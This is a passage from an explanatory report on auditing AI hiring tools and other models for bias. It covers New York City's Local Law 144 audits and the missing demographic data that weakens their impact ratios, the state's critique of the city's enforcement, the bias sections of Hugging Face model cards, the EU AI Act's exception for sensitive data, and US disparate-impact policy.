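In 53 percent of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with the nine out of 386, because a full audit has 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations). If each had a 3 percent chance of being below 0.8, about the rate among the ratios that Wright and colleagues could read, about half of all audits would contain at least one (1 − 0.97<sup>23</sup>). All the low ratios involved race.

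Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell which position the figures described in 62 percent of audits. The city lets auditors combine records from several employers, even if those employers hired for different kinds of jobs. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that probably include results from the same analyses, so an applicant to JetBlue can't see the results of JetBlue's own use of the software. As in the pymetrics records, an acceptable pooled figure can hide adverse impact in individual positions.

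About one in six reports used test data instead of data from real applicants. Some auditors produced the scores with a random number generator, so their results can't be used to judge whether the system is biased.

The researchers also found audits of HiredScore, the Workday product in Mobley's lawsuit. But the law doesn't require audits to report results by age, which Mobley needs for his collective claim.

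### Working out what the missing people could change

In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. The city's sample audit shows why this matters. The tool selected 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 percent), a ratio of 0.84. It also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race, whom the auditor left out.

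Gerchick and colleagues ask how much the ratio could change if those people were included. They keep the other groups' rates fixed and first assume the extreme case, that every missing person belongs to the group in question. They then assume that the missing people have the same racial mix as the known ones, which would make about 38 of the 250 missing people in the sample Black.

| Assumption about the 250 missing people | Black applicants | Selected | Impact ratio |
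|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 390 | 170 | 0.84 |
| All Black, all rejected | 640 | 170 | 0.51 |
| All Black, all selected | 640 | 420 | 1.27 |
| 38 Black, all rejected | 428 | 170 | 0.77 |
| 38 Black, all selected | 428 | 208 | 0.94 |

The published ratio of 0.84 is therefore compatible with both severe adverse impact and an advantage for Black applicants. Even under the milder assumption, the ratio could be above or below 0.8.

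Across the real audits that reported the number of missing people, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the first assumption and 28 percent under the second. Both figures are worst cases because they also assume that the tool rejected every missing member of the group, so the actual shares may be lower. Still, they show that a published ratio above 0.8 is often weak evidence that a tool passes.

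Auditors could easily narrow the range by publishing how many of the people with missing demographic data the tool selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If it had selected 120 of the 250, at most 130 could be rejected Black applicants, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.51 to 0.63. The city doesn't require this. It also forbids auditors to infer race from names or addresses, which is defensible because such guesses can be badly wrong, but it means the data stay missing.

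### The state checks the city

In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit that judged New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the responsible department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, carries out bias audits under the law.

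The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as audit quality and the auditor's independence. City staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The 32 companies came from lists compiled at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which produced the two studies of published audits. The city was therefore checking employers that had already published something, so it could not find those that should have published but hadn't.

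The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, monitor the yearly deadline and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found.

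An applicant who doesn't know that software screened her out has no reason to complain about a missing audit, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such software affects employees, which might supply some of the missing facts.

### Half a million model cards

Developers also publish information about bias without any law requiring it. They describe a model's purpose, training data, performance and known weaknesses in a document called a model card. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in July 2024.

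Only 64,116 cards (14 percent, down from 17 percent in 2022) had a section on risks, limitations or bias. About 85 percent of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the website's template unfilled. The remaining 9,668 cards made up 2 percent of the total. Many developers had copied the text from another card, and 2,672 cards were left after the researchers removed duplicates.

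Bias is prominent in the few sections that have content. The researchers used GPT-4o to help extract 2,863 distinct risks, and 44 percent concerned discrimination or toxic output. Only 8 percent, about 230, concerned a model working worse for some groups than for others. A warning that a speech model struggles with a particular dialect could help a buyer, but many warnings are much vaguer, such as one that a model "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models".

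Copying a section on bias isn't always a fault, since a model adapted from another may inherit the original's biases. But the adaptation can add new biases, which a copied section won't cover. Many models on the site have few users, so leaving their cards blank may do little harm.

Other counts vary with the sample. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 models on the same site in which 18 percent included information about bias. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 60 percent of 100 cards addressed bias and fairness, though often superficially. That smaller sample may have contained more well-documented models. None of these studies tested the models, so a card that doesn't mention bias may describe a fair model, a biased one, or one that nobody has checked.

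### Europe's exception for sensitive data

Much of the data missing from New York's audits is about race. The problem is greater in Europe, because EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. A company there can test its software for bias by sex more easily than by religion. In *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, van Bekkum (2024) examines the conflict between anti-discrimination and data protection law, and the exception in the EU's AI Act of 2024 that was meant to resolve it.

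The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the exception is now in a new article. Under *Art. 4a AI Act*, providers of high-risk systems "may exceptionally process special categories of personal data" to detect and correct bias, as far as strictly necessary. Providers are the companies that develop a system, and high-risk uses include hiring and credit. Providers must protect people's rights and meet a list of conditions. The first is that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough.

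A lender's software would probably meet that condition, because invented applicants can't show how real Muslim applicants fared. The developer of a speech recogniser might find it harder to meet, because she could often recruit volunteers to be recorded.

The argument for the exception is that nobody can find a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to them. The European Commission's proposal, which the Council of the EU published, went further and argued for letting both providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) process data on group membership for all AI systems and models. This would have helped with hiring, where the employer often holds records that the vendor lacks.

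Letting companies use data on religion or ethnicity to look for bias raises an old dilemma about recording minorities, since a list of such data can leak or be used against them. Limiting the use to what is "strictly necessary" reduces that danger, but a cautious company's lawyers may then decide that it is safer not to look. Permission to use the data also doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

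The duty to examine training data for bias will take effect later than planned. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). One reason is that the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026.

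Supporters of the delay can point to New York, where unclear duties let employers interpret the law for themselves. But the delay harms applicants whom a biased system rejects before December 2027. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the amendments for the opposite reason, calling them "more cosmetic than real" because the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU has only postponed those demands.

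### American policy since Executive Order 14281

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion and the FTC's withdrawal followed in 2026, though applicants can still sue under Title VII.

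The order mainly argues that liability for unequal results, even when nobody meant to discriminate, pushes employers to choose people by race to avoid lawsuits. This argument has some merit, since an employer that fears any ratio below 0.8 may adjust its decisions until the ratio reaches that level, even if there is a good reason for the gap. But an employer with a good reason can already use the defence of business necessity.

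The objection is that a rule against only intentional discrimination hardly reaches software. The hospital program could rank Black patients too low without anyone wishing them ill. Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed early, so if the law had covered only intent, his case would probably have ended before Workday had to disclose anything. Federal agencies can demand records that applicants can't get, so their withdrawal also removes one of the few ways to get information that vendors keep secret.

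The policy weakens New York's law too. Wright and colleagues write that the risk of federal enforcement was supposed to help make employers act on a bad audit. Employers may now feel safer publishing one, though private lawsuits remain a reason not to. The city's formula for the impact ratio should remain in place if the EEOC rescinds its part of the Uniform Guidelines, because the city wrote the formula into its own rule. But the city's categories come from the federal reporting form, so a change to that form could change which groups New York's auditors have to count.
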